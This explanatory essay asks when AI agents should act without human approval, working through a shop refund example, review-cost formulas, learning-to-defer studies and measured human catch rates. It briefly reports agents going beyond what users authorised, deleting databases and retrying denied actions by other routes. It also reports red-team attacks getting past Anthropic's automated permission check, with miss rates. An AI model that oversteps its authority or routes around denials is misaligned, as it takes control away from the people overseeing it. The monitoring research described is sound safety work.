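# When AI systems should move from recommending decisions to taking them

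## What changes when an AI system acts instead of recommending

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems only make recommendations, which have no effect until a person acts on them. Others act themselves, either after a person approves the action or without asking anyone. The same software can often work in any of these ways, so whoever runs it has to choose. They may change that choice later, when a system that has only given advice seems ready to act.

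An online shop might use a language model, the kind of AI system that reads and writes text, to check refund requests. The shop refunds damaged goods if the customer reports the damage within 30 days of delivery. A customer writes on 20 April that a blender arrived cracked and asks for the $80 back. The model looks up the order, which gives the delivery date as 03/04, meaning 4 March. It reads the date as 3 April and concludes that the late request is in time.

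If the system only advises, it recommends a refund in a note beside the request. A clerk then opens the order, checks the date, and either sends the money or refuses. If the system has misread the date, the error does no harm unless the clerk accepts it. Even then, it can affect only as many customers in a day as she handles.

If the system acts after approval, it prepares the refund with the amount and account filled in, and the clerk presses a button to approve it. She can still stop the error before the money moves, but she is now checking the system's decision instead of making her own, and the date may be on another screen. She also handles more requests in an hour, which is usually why a shop would arrange the work this way.

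If the system acts alone, the refund goes out within seconds, before anyone can see the error and stop it. Someone may find it later in a log or an audit, but then the shop has to recover $80 from a customer who did nothing dishonest. Until then, the system keeps misreading dates in that format. If it handles 2,000 requests a day and gets one in a hundred wrong for this reason, it makes 20 mistakes a day, or 140 before a weekly audit finds them. The same misreading can also lead the system to refuse a customer who qualified, and the shop may learn of that only if she complains.

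The model is equally accurate in all three versions. The versions differ in who can stop a mistake, how soon it takes effect and how many cases it reaches. Real failures have followed this pattern. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, notes that AI systems in live use have deleted working databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. It traces the damage to tools that let the systems take irreversible actions. A system that can only analyse may mislead its user, but it cannot delete the database itself. Stein adds that many products run on the same few underlying models, so one faulty update could spread the same error well beyond a single shop.

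Advising and acting are less distinct than they appear in the refund desk example. A clerk who follows every recommendation is no longer making the decisions, so the law sometimes treats the recommendation itself as the decision.

### Agents, autonomy and the loop

People usually call a system that acts an "AI agent", but they do not agree on what the term covers. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, compare two companies' definitions. OpenAI calls agents "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic's definition depends on whether a language model directs its own process and its own use of tools. Both definitions require some independence, which makes them awkward to use when asking how much independence an agent should have. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, leave the degree of independence open. They define an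 agent as a software system that contains one or more AI models, operates in some environment and takes actions there. By this definition, the refund system is an agent even if it waits for a click before every payment.

Autonomy is how far a system may act without a person's approval. It differs from capability, which is what the system can do. Feng and colleagues argue that developers can set the two separately. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each step, while a weak one can run unattended if its task is simple and narrow enough. They also separate autonomy from the range of tools an agent has. Their example is an agent that can only call a calculator but has a great deal of autonomy because it runs all day in the background.

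Stein makes the same point by comparing products. Amazon's Alexa and Apple's Siri ask the user for input at most steps. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can work through many steps from one instruction and has a mode that skips permission requests. A user can turn on that mode without making the model any better at programming.

An agent's skill and the autonomy its design allows are hard to measure separately in practice. In a test that Feng and colleagues sketch, an evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no user to help, then adds more and more help until the agent reaches a chosen success rate. The agent's level of autonomy is the least user involvement with which it succeeds. But an agent that fails the first round may lack the skill, or its design may make it stop and wait for a user who is not there. The evaluator can't tell which from the score alone. The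 difference matters to the shop because only the agent that waits would improve if the shop stopped asking it to wait.

Three further terms describe where the person stands:

- With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before it takes effect.
- With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person monitors it and can step in.
- With a human out of the loop, nobody approves the action and nobody watches closely enough to stop it.

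Whether a person is on the loop or out of it depends on the time they have to intervene as much as on staffing. A clerk who watches a live list of refunds is nominally on the loop, but if each payment goes out within two seconds, she can only prevent later mistakes. Holding every payment for an hour would give her time to stop a mistaken refund before it is paid.

### Scales of automation

Engineers were grading the division of work between people and machines long before language models. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles with cameras and mechanical arms. Their ten-level scale runs from manual operation to a machine that performs the whole task unaided. They thought full autonomy was unlikely for the work they had in mind, and the levels in between were of more practical interest. Some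 laboratory work of the period kept a human on the loop, with time to intervene. An operator could record a sequence for taking a nut off a bolt, let the computer run it, and take back control by pulling on the control stick or pressing a stop button.

A single ladder doesn't show, though, that a machine may do one part of a task entirely and another not at all. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides a task into four functions, each of which a designer can automate to a different degree: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. At the refund desk, these are finding the order, checking whether the request falls within the 30 days, deciding whether to refund, and sending the money.

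The advisory system already gathers the information, analyses it and proposes a choice, leaving the clerk to adopt that choice and carry it out. Automating these remaining steps removes the last point at which someone could have caught the wrong date, even though the change can look small because so little is left to automate. Parasuraman and colleagues also observe that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, as it did for the clerk who went from deciding to checking.

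Feng and colleagues base their scale on the user instead of the machine. They define five user roles and illustrate each with the same agent and the same request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, so that only the user's role varies. The table applies the roles to the refund desk.

| User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do | At the refund desk |
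|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps on request; may suggest actions but does not carry them out unapproved | Plans and directs all the work | The clerk handles each request and asks the agent to find the order |
| Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user | Edits the plan, divides the tasks, takes over at any time | The agent takes simple requests while the clerk takes disputes |
| Consultant | Leads the work and asks for advice and preferences | Gives feedback, pauses the agent, asks for changes | The agent works through the queue and asks how to treat an odd complaint |
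| Approver | Works alone until it is stuck or reaches a consequential action | Approves or rejects; names beforehand which actions need approval | The agent pays small refunds and waits for a click on large ones |
| Observer | Makes every decision and works around obstacles | Reads the logs; can use an emergency off-switch | The agent pays everything, and the clerk can only shut it down |

The fit is imperfect in two ways. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request. At a refund desk that would be the customer, but a shop would not let customers approve their own refunds, so the table treats the clerk as the user. Under their definition, the user may also be another AI system, so an agent with an "approver" does not necessarily have a human in the loop.

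The five roles also do not match the loop terms one for one. A person who must approve every action is closer to the operator than to the approver, who sees only the actions that someone has marked as needing a decision. Under an approver, the agent takes all other actions on its own. The observer is on the loop only in a minimal sense, because her off-switch stops all the agent's work and does not let her correct an individual refund.

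### One system, many permissions

Autonomy should be set by kind of action because some mistakes do more harm than others and the system's reliability may vary with the request. The refund system reads orders, writes to customers, pays money and perhaps closes accounts. A wrong lookup wastes a second. A wrong $80 refund is a small loss compared with a wrong $3,000 refund, and closing an honest customer's account may lose that customer for good. The system may also handle claims for cracked blenders well but disputes over who cracked them badly. A single permission for the whole system would either be strict enough for the most dangerous actions, so that clerks spent their days approving lookups, or loose enough for the safest, so that the system closed accounts without review.

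So the useful unit is a narrow type of decision, such as "refunds under $100 for goods damaged in delivery". A shop can let the system issue these refunds, require approval for larger ones, and have it pass disputes to a person, which is called deferral. Some products already work this way. Stein describes how a settings file in Claude Code permits or blocks particular tools, while the riskier general ones, such as fetching data from a website, still require the user's review. Even in high-stakes occupations, the published tools mostly serve lower-stakes tasks. Medical tools, for example, process images but do not authorise prescriptions.

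Granting permission tool by tool works well when each tool does one thing, such as sending cryptocurrency, because its purpose and risk are clear. But an agent can use a web browser to look up a delivery date, pay a supplier or download malicious software, and permission to use the browser covers all three. Stein suggests that future systems could tie permission to the context in which the agent uses such a tool, and that developers and regulators could require a human to authenticate large transfers or legal registrations. A person or program would then have to recognise consequential actions as they come up, which Feng and colleagues list among the open problems for agents that work under an approver. The refund system's mistake about the date shows why this is difficult, since the system detected nothing unusual about the payment.

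### The spread of tools that act

Many more developers face these choices now than two years ago. There is little public information on what agents do in use, so Stein counted the tools available to them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to other software. A developer wraps a service, such as a calendar or a payment system, in a small program called an MCP server, and any compatible agent can then use the tools it offers. Stein collected 73,338 candidate servers from the code-sharing site GitHub and from Smithery, a registry of MCP servers, and after filtering kept 19,388, which together offered 177,436 tools.

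A language model sorted the tools into three groups. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, such as by editing a file, sending an email or steering a drone. To check this, fourteen people with postgraduate degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 tools, and their labels matched the model's 81% of the time. Action tools correspond roughly to the last of Parasuraman and colleagues' four functions.

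Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. (A chart in the AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a shorter account of the same study, starts the rise at 24%.) Among tools from registered companies, the share rose from 21% to 71%. Much of the growth came from tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer, the kind that per-tool permissions handle worst. The number of servers able to make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The AI Security Institute notes that these are concentrated in cryptocurrency, where transactions may be impossible to reverse.

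The figures have limits. Stein could match only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers to download counts. A download means that someone installed a server, whether or not an agent ever called it, and the method counts each installation as one use of every tool on that server. Software and IT tools account for 90% of server downloads, and Stein cautions that the data may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. Only 36% of the tools published, as opposed to downloaded, are action tools. *Island flags security concerns in nearly half of MCP servers* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a later scan by the security company Island that covered 475,865 tools. That scan used a different counting method, so the gap between the totals does not measure growth.

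Download records also do not show whether an agent with a payment tool must wait for a person's approval before each payment, and better counting would not fix this. The study is therefore good evidence that developers increasingly equip agents to act, but weak evidence of how often they let agents act alone. A survey that Stein cites addresses that question more directly. It found that 68% of the people deploying agents limited how long the agents ran on their own, typically to ten steps or fewer before a human stepped in.

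Anyone who restricts what an AI agent can do on its own will at some point consider loosening those restrictions for some kinds of action. They then need to know what evidence would justify doing so, given that the agent's record so far comes from work that people were checking. They also need to know whether some decisions should stay with people regardless of the evidence.

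## When acting costs less than asking

A shop pays for every review, but a review saves money only when the action is wrong and the reviewer notices. Suppose the refund system also handles larger claims, and the shop must decide whether a clerk should approve each one. The shop needs six quantities to compare the cost of review with the savings.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
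| p | Chance that the proposed action is wrong | 0.02 |
| L | Loss if a wrong action goes through | $500 |
| d | Catch rate: share of wrong actions the reviewer stops | 0.15 or 0.6 |
| f | False block rate: share of right actions the reviewer wrongly stops | 0.01 |
| B | Loss from blocking a right action | $10 |
| c | Cost of one review, delay included | $2 |

If the system acts alone, its expected loss per action is pL. If a clerk reviews each action, she misses a share 1 − d of the wrong ones, which leaves a loss of p(1 − d)L. She also blocks some right actions, at an expected cost of (1 − p)fB, and every review costs c. Review is cheaper when these three amounts add up to less than pL, which simplifies to:

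pdL > c + (1 − p)fB

The left side is the loss the clerk prevents per action, and the right side is what she costs, which is 2 + 0.98 × 0.01 × 10, or $2.098. A clerk who catches 15% of wrong refunds saves 0.02 × 0.15 × 500 = $1.50, which is less than she costs, so the shop does better to let the system pay refunds without her approval. A clerk who catches 60% saves $6, well above her cost. The break-even catch rate is about 21%. The system makes the same number of mistakes in both cases, so its accuracy alone doesn't determine whether it should act without approval.

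If a wrong action costs $50,000 instead of $500, even the weak clerk saves $150 per action. But she still misses 85% of the errors, which leaves an expected loss of $850 per action. The rule only compares acting alone with acting after review, so a shop facing such a loss should also consider not using the system for those claims.

The formula treats d and f as fixed, but a clerk who rejects anything slightly odd will raise both. It also leaves out any losses that follow once she has caught an error. If someone then has to redo the work, the saving is smaller.

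### Reviewing some cases and not others

An average error rate can hide large differences between cases. Suppose that four-fifths of the refund requests are plain ones, which the system gets wrong 0.5% of the time, and the rest are unusual ones, which it gets wrong 8% of the time. The average is still 2%. Solving the rule for p gives the error probability above which review pays:

p* = (c + fB) / (dL + fB)

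The threshold is 0.7% for the clerk who catches 60% and 2.8% for the clerk who catches 15%, so both should review only the unusual requests. The weaker clerk, who would cost more than she saved if she checked everything, now saves more than she costs. The stronger clerk saves the shop about $480 more per thousand requests than if she checked them all, and does a fifth of the work.

The best-known rule of this kind comes from pattern recognition, where a machine that sorts inputs into classes may decline to sort some of them. Chow derived the rule in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). As *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* states it, the machine should abstain when its expected loss from answering exceeds the cost of abstaining. In the refund example, this means sending a request to the reviewer when pL > c, which is the basic rule with a perfect reviewer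 (d = 1 and f = 0). With the shop's figures, such a reviewer should see every request with more than a 0.4% chance of error.

Chow's rule sets a fixed penalty for passing a case on, as though whoever receives it were equally good at every case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) drop that assumption in *Predict Responsibly*. They give the example of a model that detects melanoma but performs badly on a type without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at that type, the patient is better off with the uncertain model, even though Chow's rule would pass the case to the doctor. Likewise, if a doctor's decisions are biased against some group of patients, a less biased model should defer less often on that group. Madras and colleagues call their method "learning to defer" and prove that the older approach is the special case in which the person's expected loss is the same on every example.

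Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, state the resulting rule for the case where all errors cost the same and deferring is free. The system should defer if the person is at least as likely to be right on this case. If the person's time costs c, the system should defer when its error probability minus the person's, multiplied by the cost of an error, L, exceeds c. Suppose the system would be wrong 10% of the time on some kind of request. If the clerk would be wrong 9% of the time, deferring saves an average of $5 and costs $2, so the system should defer. If she would be wrong 9.8% of the time, deferring saves only $1, so the system should act.

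Training a system first and comparing its confidence with the person's afterwards can fail, as an example from Mozannar and Sontag shows. In it, an expert is perfect on the larger of two groups of cases, and the model can only draw a single straight boundary between classes. If the model is trained alone on all the cases, it fits neither group. If its training also takes the expert's record into account, the boundary can be fitted to the smaller group, since she already handles the larger one.

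The evidence for learning to defer comes largely from simulated people. Madras and colleagues simulated three, one accurate, one biased and one inconsistent, and Mozannar and Sontag used synthetic experts for their chest X-ray test. Training also requires a record of right answers and the person's past decisions.

### When reviewers' time is limited

Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) ask in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* how to spend a fixed amount of human effort. They used photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors grade for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. Several doctors had graded each photograph separately, and a group had then discussed it and agreed on a grade, which the researchers treated as correct.

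Individual doctors made errors on roughly 5.5% of images and the algorithm on 4%. But doctors were less likely to err than the algorithm on about 5% of the images, and a second model could partly predict which ones. Raghu and colleagues ranked the images by the algorithm's predicted advantage over the doctors, automated those at the top, and had the doctors this freed give extra grades to the rest. The error rate fell to roughly 3.5%, lower than if the algorithm had handled every image. Some of that gain came from having more doctors look at each difficult image.

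So at the refund desk, a request that passes the test pdL > c + (1 − p)fB is no longer guaranteed a review. If 300 requests pass and the clerk has time for 100, she should check the 100 where the left side exceeds the right by the most. The true cost of checking one request is then the benefit she forgoes by not checking another.

Raghu and colleagues also consider a hospital that counts an algorithm's error as much worse than a doctor's. Even that hospital might automate a good deal, because they could pick out a group of images, 44% of the test set, on which the algorithm made no errors. Using only the algorithm's own uncertainty, they could still pick out an error-free group of 35%. The test set was small, so these results do not establish that the algorithm would make no errors on new patients.

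### What to show people in the remaining cases

When an AI passes a case to a person, someone must still decide whether that person should see the AI's opinion. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested this with volunteers who judged whether statements from Wikipedia were true. The AI, OpenAI's GPT-4o without internet access, estimated the probability that each statement was true.

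In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements after seeing the AI's probability estimate for each one. When the estimate was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so their judgment improved on the AI's. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow the AI. The second stage compared five arrangements.

| Arrangement | Share judged correctly |
|---|---|
| People judge everything without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
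| People judge everything and see the estimate | 72.3% |
| People judge everything and see one of three levels | 72.5% |
| AI decides confident cases; people judge the rest without the estimate | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases; people judge the rest and see the estimate | 74.9% |

Full automation would have scored 73.3%. Dividing the cases between people and the AI beat giving them all to either one, and showing people the AI's estimate in the uncertain cases made almost no difference. The estimate helped much more when people had to judge every case, although they also put in less effort when they could see it. People did worse than the AI on the cases where it was confident because they tended to trust their own information too much. In *Combining Human Expertise*, by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, radiologists underused AI advice for a different reason, distrust of the AI.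 The best design again gave most cases either to the person alone or to the AI alone.

The 2026 revision of the fact-checking study estimates the effect of using a better model. With GPT-5.6 Sol and web search, the share of statements best left to people falls from 45.5% to 13.9%, and the accuracy advantage over full automation falls from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. For every 250 statements, people would check about 35 and gain about one more correct answer. At the volunteers' average of 47 seconds per statement, that takes nearly half an hour. Agarwal and colleagues maximised accuracy without counting this time. If it were counted, as in the basic rule, many of these reviews might not be worthwhile. The estimate reuses the volunteers' behaviour with the older model, as none worked with Sol.

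### Agents that judge their own confidence

All these schemes need the probability of error in each case, and often only the system itself can supply it. Its probabilities are calibrated if it is wrong in about 2% of the cases where it estimates a 2% chance of error. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of case. At the refund desk, a system that reports half its true chance of error would report a 1.2% risk as 0.6%, which is below the strong clerk's threshold, so it would pay without asking.

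In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested how eight language models decide when to ask a person. Each model predicted a recorded human decision or judgment, such as whether a lender approved a loan or whether readers called a comment toxic. It then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate to a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju assume that escalation always produces the right answer, so the ideal agent acts only when its chance of being right is at least 1 − c/L, where c is the penalty for escalating and L is the penalty for a mistake. If L is four times c, that threshold is 75%.

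To separate the models' caution from their self-knowledge, the experimenters told them how accurate a simple statistical rule was on cases of that kind. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when accuracy was about 53%, while GPT-5-nano escalated half the time when it was about 91%. The two models come from the same family, and neither size nor design predicted which would be more cautious. Because the models tested were mostly small or older, their exact thresholds matter less than the fact that a buyer could not have predicted them.

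The experimenters then withheld the figure and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. The models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of the combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its actual 78%, but the average hid large errors in individual conditions, from 38 points too low on loans to 27 points too high on toxic comments.

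Stating the costs in the prompt helped most when the model also reasoned at length before choosing. The combination raised the share of correct choices between acting and asking from 62.0% to 78.8% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 64.7% to 87.1% for GPT-5-mini, though the reasoning runs used only 50 scenarios per condition. Training Qwen on worked calculations raised its share to nearly 100%, including on a subject absent from its training. This training taught the model to apply the rule, which is easier than estimating its own accuracy. The prompt still supplied the accuracy figure, and without it the trained model made figures up and its score fell to about 84%.

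Good calibration would still not settle whose judgment to use. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) considers rules that combine several forecasters' probabilities without any other information about them. No such rule is guaranteed to do at least as well as the worst forecaster unless it effectively always follows the same one. One forecaster's high confidence does not solve the problem, because another may have information that makes the case look quite different. Learning to defer avoids this result by using data on where each forecaster makes mistakes.

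An agent can also defer to another model instead of a person, which lowers c. In *ReDAct* (2026), a small language model proposes each step of a task, and a larger one takes over any step where the small model's uncertainty passes a threshold. The larger model reasons from scratch instead of checking the proposal. Deferring this way helps less when the larger model makes the same mistakes as the small one.

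### Losses the simple rule miscounts

L depends on what the shop can do after a mistake. If it can recall a payment, L is roughly the cost of noticing the mistake and recalling the money. If it paid in cryptocurrency, L is the whole sum. When a payment can't be reversed, waiting can also be useful even if the clerk isn't consulted. Suppose the courier's delivery report arrives a day after the request and exposes 30% of wrong refunds. Holding each irreversible payment for that day saves an average of 0.02 × 0.3 × 500 = $3 per refund, so the hold is worthwhile if the delay costs less than that. For a payment the shop can easily recall, the hold is worth almost nothing, since the shop could pay now and take the money back when the report came.

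Waiting can also do permanent harm. A refund blocked today can go out tomorrow, but an order for urgent medicine may be useless by then. In such cases B may be as large as L, and a cautious reviewer with a high false block rate may do more damage than the system.

Engineering guides often treat irreversibility as reason enough to ask for approval. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an agent escalate if its chance of success is below a threshold, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds a spending limit. This rule is easy to program and needs no estimate of L. But nobody can unsend an email, so an agent that sends 200 routine delivery notices would need 200 approvals, most of them pointless. The rule also ignores the catch rate. If the clerk is unlikely to spot a wrong deletion, making deletion reversible, for instance by keeping files for 30 days, may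 be better than asking her to approve it.

When one model keeps making the same mistake, catching it once saves L plus all the later losses this prevents, so checking a sample can be worthwhile even when checking every case is not. The system described earlier misreads dates in 1% of 2,000 daily requests, at $80 a mistake, and is audited once a week. Having the weak clerk check a single request saves 0.01 × 0.15 × 80 = $0.12 on average and costs about $2.10, so by the basic rule she should not check any. But if she checks a random 100 requests on the first day, at a cost of $210, she has about a 14% chance of catching at least one of the 20 wrong refunds. If the shop then fixes the fault at once, it avoids 120 further mistakes, which would have cost $9,600. The expected saving from checking the sample is therefore about $1,340.

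The same average error rate can also carry a much larger worst-case loss. A 2% error rate might mean 40 wrong refunds every day, or a 2% chance each day that a faulty update makes all 2,000 wrong. The expected loss is $3,200 a day either way, but the faulty update would cost the second shop $160,000 in one day. If that would bankrupt the shop, the harm is greater than that of 2,000 separate $80 losses, so L has to rise with the number of cases that can fail together. A daily limit on total payments caps the day's loss, whatever the value of p.

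The rule can also allow every step in a sequence that does serious harm. An agent might change a customer's bank details, which is easy to undo, and then issue a refund within its limit. If a fraudster requested the change, the refund goes to him. An agent with a limit of $100 per refund can also pay out $900 in ten refunds of $90. Errors accumulate too, so an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 20 independent steps without error only 82% of the time.

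The shop should therefore apply the rule to the whole sequence of steps, with p as the chance that the sequence goes wrong and L as the loss at its end. It should limit the total across steps and require a review before the step that makes the earlier ones hard to undo. A scheme like *ReDAct*, which measures uncertainty one step at a time, would miss the bank-details fraud if the agent were confident about both steps.

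### When p or L is unknown

A rough range for L is often enough. With the weak clerk and a 2% error rate, review pays once L exceeds about $700. A shop that does not know whether wrongly closing a business customer's account would cost it $5,000 or $50,000 can still conclude that a clerk should look first. A rough range also works for p, since the shop only needs to know whether p is above or below the threshold.

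If p is too uncertain even for that, people can measure it before the system acts alone. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, study systems in which one AI component proposes an answer and another scores it, with several attempts allowed. They prove that raising the score required for release, or allowing fewer attempts, does not necessarily lower the error rate among released answers. In their method, experts mark the answers that the system would release on pilot tasks. The organisation then uses a statistical test to identify combinations of score threshold and attempt limit whose error rate is convincingly below its tolerance, and adopts the one that automates the most.

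On questions about financial reports, with an error tolerance of 5%, the share of tasks automated rose from 2.50% to 24.17% as experts marked more answers, leaving about three-quarters to people. About 1.20% of the released answers were wrong. Simpler rules that relied on consistently high scores either broke the 5% limit or automated at most 1.30% of tasks. The guarantee holds only while the system and the mix of tasks stay the same, and it limits how often errors occur but not how much harm each one does.

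When L is unknown, the shop should limit the possible damage. It may not be able to estimate the harm from an agent with access to its bank account, but it can give the agent an account that holds $1,000. Where no such cap exists, it can sort tasks by kind. *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) does this by assigning roles to AI according to a task's risk and complexity. But categories are coarse. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) points out that people delegate by category because they cannot see every factor that matters in a particular case. "Refunds for damaged goods" may include both a cracked blender and an organised fraud, and the shop will not know which it has handed to the agent.

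If the shop can neither estimate the loss nor cap it, adding a clerk's approval is not enough, because a share 1 − d of an unknown and possibly enormous loss still gets through. Until the shop can do one or the other, a person should keep making the decision, working it out for herself, and the system should only advise.

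## What human reviewers catch and miss

In the refund example, the shop's choice depended on whether the clerk caught 15% or 60% of wrong refunds. Measured catch rates vary even more widely, largely because organisations set up reviewers' work differently.

To stop the mistaken refund for the cracked blender, the clerk needs five things. She needs a reason to look closely at this request when the last 200 were fine. She needs the delivery date and the courier's date format, which expose the error. She needs time to compare the delivery date with the date of the request, and enough skill to notice that the delivery date is ambiguous. She also needs the authority to refuse the refund without missing her targets or having to argue with her manager.

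A reviewer catches a mistaken refund only if she looks closely at the request, has the right date on screen, and recognises the problem. If any one of these is missing, the refund goes out with her approval, so improving the others may achieve little. Suppose she looks closely at half of the requests, has the right date on screen for 80% of those, and recognises the problem in 70% of the cases where she could. She catches 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 28% of the errors. Training her to recognise the problem in all of those cases would raise that only to 40%.

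### Why it is hard to watch a machine

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described industrial operators who had gone from running a process to watching a machine run it. A company installs automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working properly. But people struggle to keep their attention on an uneventful display for more than about half an hour. When something goes wrong, the operator has to take over in the most difficult conditions, using skills he has had little chance to practise. A more reliable machine makes this worse because it gives him less practice at handling faults.

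Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested for it with a simulated flight task in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). All participants had reliable gauges, and some also had an automated aid that was usually right. Those with the aid tended to miss events that it failed to announce, and they sometimes followed its prompts even when the gauges showed that the prompts were wrong.

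The clerk can make both kinds of mistake. If the refund system flags suspicious claims, she may stop checking the ones it hasn't flagged. If it wrongly proposes a refund, she may approve it even though she can see the delivery date that rules it out.

### Approving without reading

AI agents such as Claude Code can ask programmers many times a day to allow a command before running it. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone doesn't show how well users review commands, because most commands are harmless. If one command in a hundred were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%.

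*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. These developers can and do check their agents' code, but they don't extend that habit to the commands the agents run along the way. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents were more likely to approve actions without close review, so ignorance of the risk is probably not the main cause. However, the sample was not representative, and heavy users may both hear of more incidents and face more approval prompts.

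This behaviour is usually called approval fatigue. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. A tool that treated those approvals as the user's preferences would learn to allow whatever a tired user had let through.

Even a user who reads every approval prompt may lack the information to judge it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and files. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security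 as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in commercial tools show only a raw command on a single line.

The authority to refuse can also be weaker than it looks. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for another path after a user denies permission. This often helps, because the agent may find a safer method. But the agent may also propose the same harmful action in a different form, which the user then has to recognise again. At the refund desk, a clerk who must justify every refusal in writing, but no approvals, can refuse but has a strong incentive not to.

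### One dangerous command and 1,053 testers

Measuring how often reviewers catch errors requires knowing which actions are wrong, so Anthropic planted an error in a coding study of 1,053 professional testers, whom it hired through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

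The testers stopped the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a separate AI model reviews the agent's actions before they run. Auto mode stopped 937 of them, or 89%.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the check let through, about 5%. If they had behaved the same way with the check in place, adding the testers would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. They might have read each prompt more carefully with fewer to answer, but the experiment did not test this.

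Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's blocking rate did not change. Fatigue explains only part of the result, since even fresh testers approved more than four out of five dangerous commands.

The study has several weaknesses. Anthropic was testing its own product, and an agent that interrupts people less is easier to sell. The testers were not working on their own projects, and a developer whose own database was at risk might have checked more carefully. Anthropic also doesn't report how often safe commands were blocked in the experiment. This matters because a check can stop many dangerous commands just by blocking many commands, safe or not.

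Obviously dangerous commands are also easy for an automated check to catch. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports a test of an earlier version of its check on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. The check missed 17% of them and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also came from actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, so it left out any harm that nobody noticed.

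Anthropic wrote in the same report that the check did not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and might make things worse for people who already checked every action carefully. Anthropic's August study compared the check with people clicking through prompts, which is a much lower standard than careful review.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company that worked with Anthropic, wrote attacks meant to get past the check. The check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent test, run before the August changes, in which the check missed 81% of unauthorised actions. The tasks in that test were deliberately ambiguous and very different from ordinary use.

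Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions where users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Another limitation is that an AI model graded the harm.

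On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, but enterprise customers still had to turn it on. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a later release made it the starting mode on every plan. In this mode, users no longer approve most actions beforehand and, at best, monitor them and intervene if needed.

The company behind the programming tool Cursor has made a similar change for new users. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak give the same reason, that people stop reading carefully after enough prompts. Cursor's automated reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it examines, and about 7% of conversations are interrupted at least once. These figures measure convenience, not how many harmful actions get through.

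### Reviewers who did better

Human reviewers sometimes catch more than one dangerous action in seven. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the task, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who decided whether to allow each action themselves blocked 59.6% of these seven.

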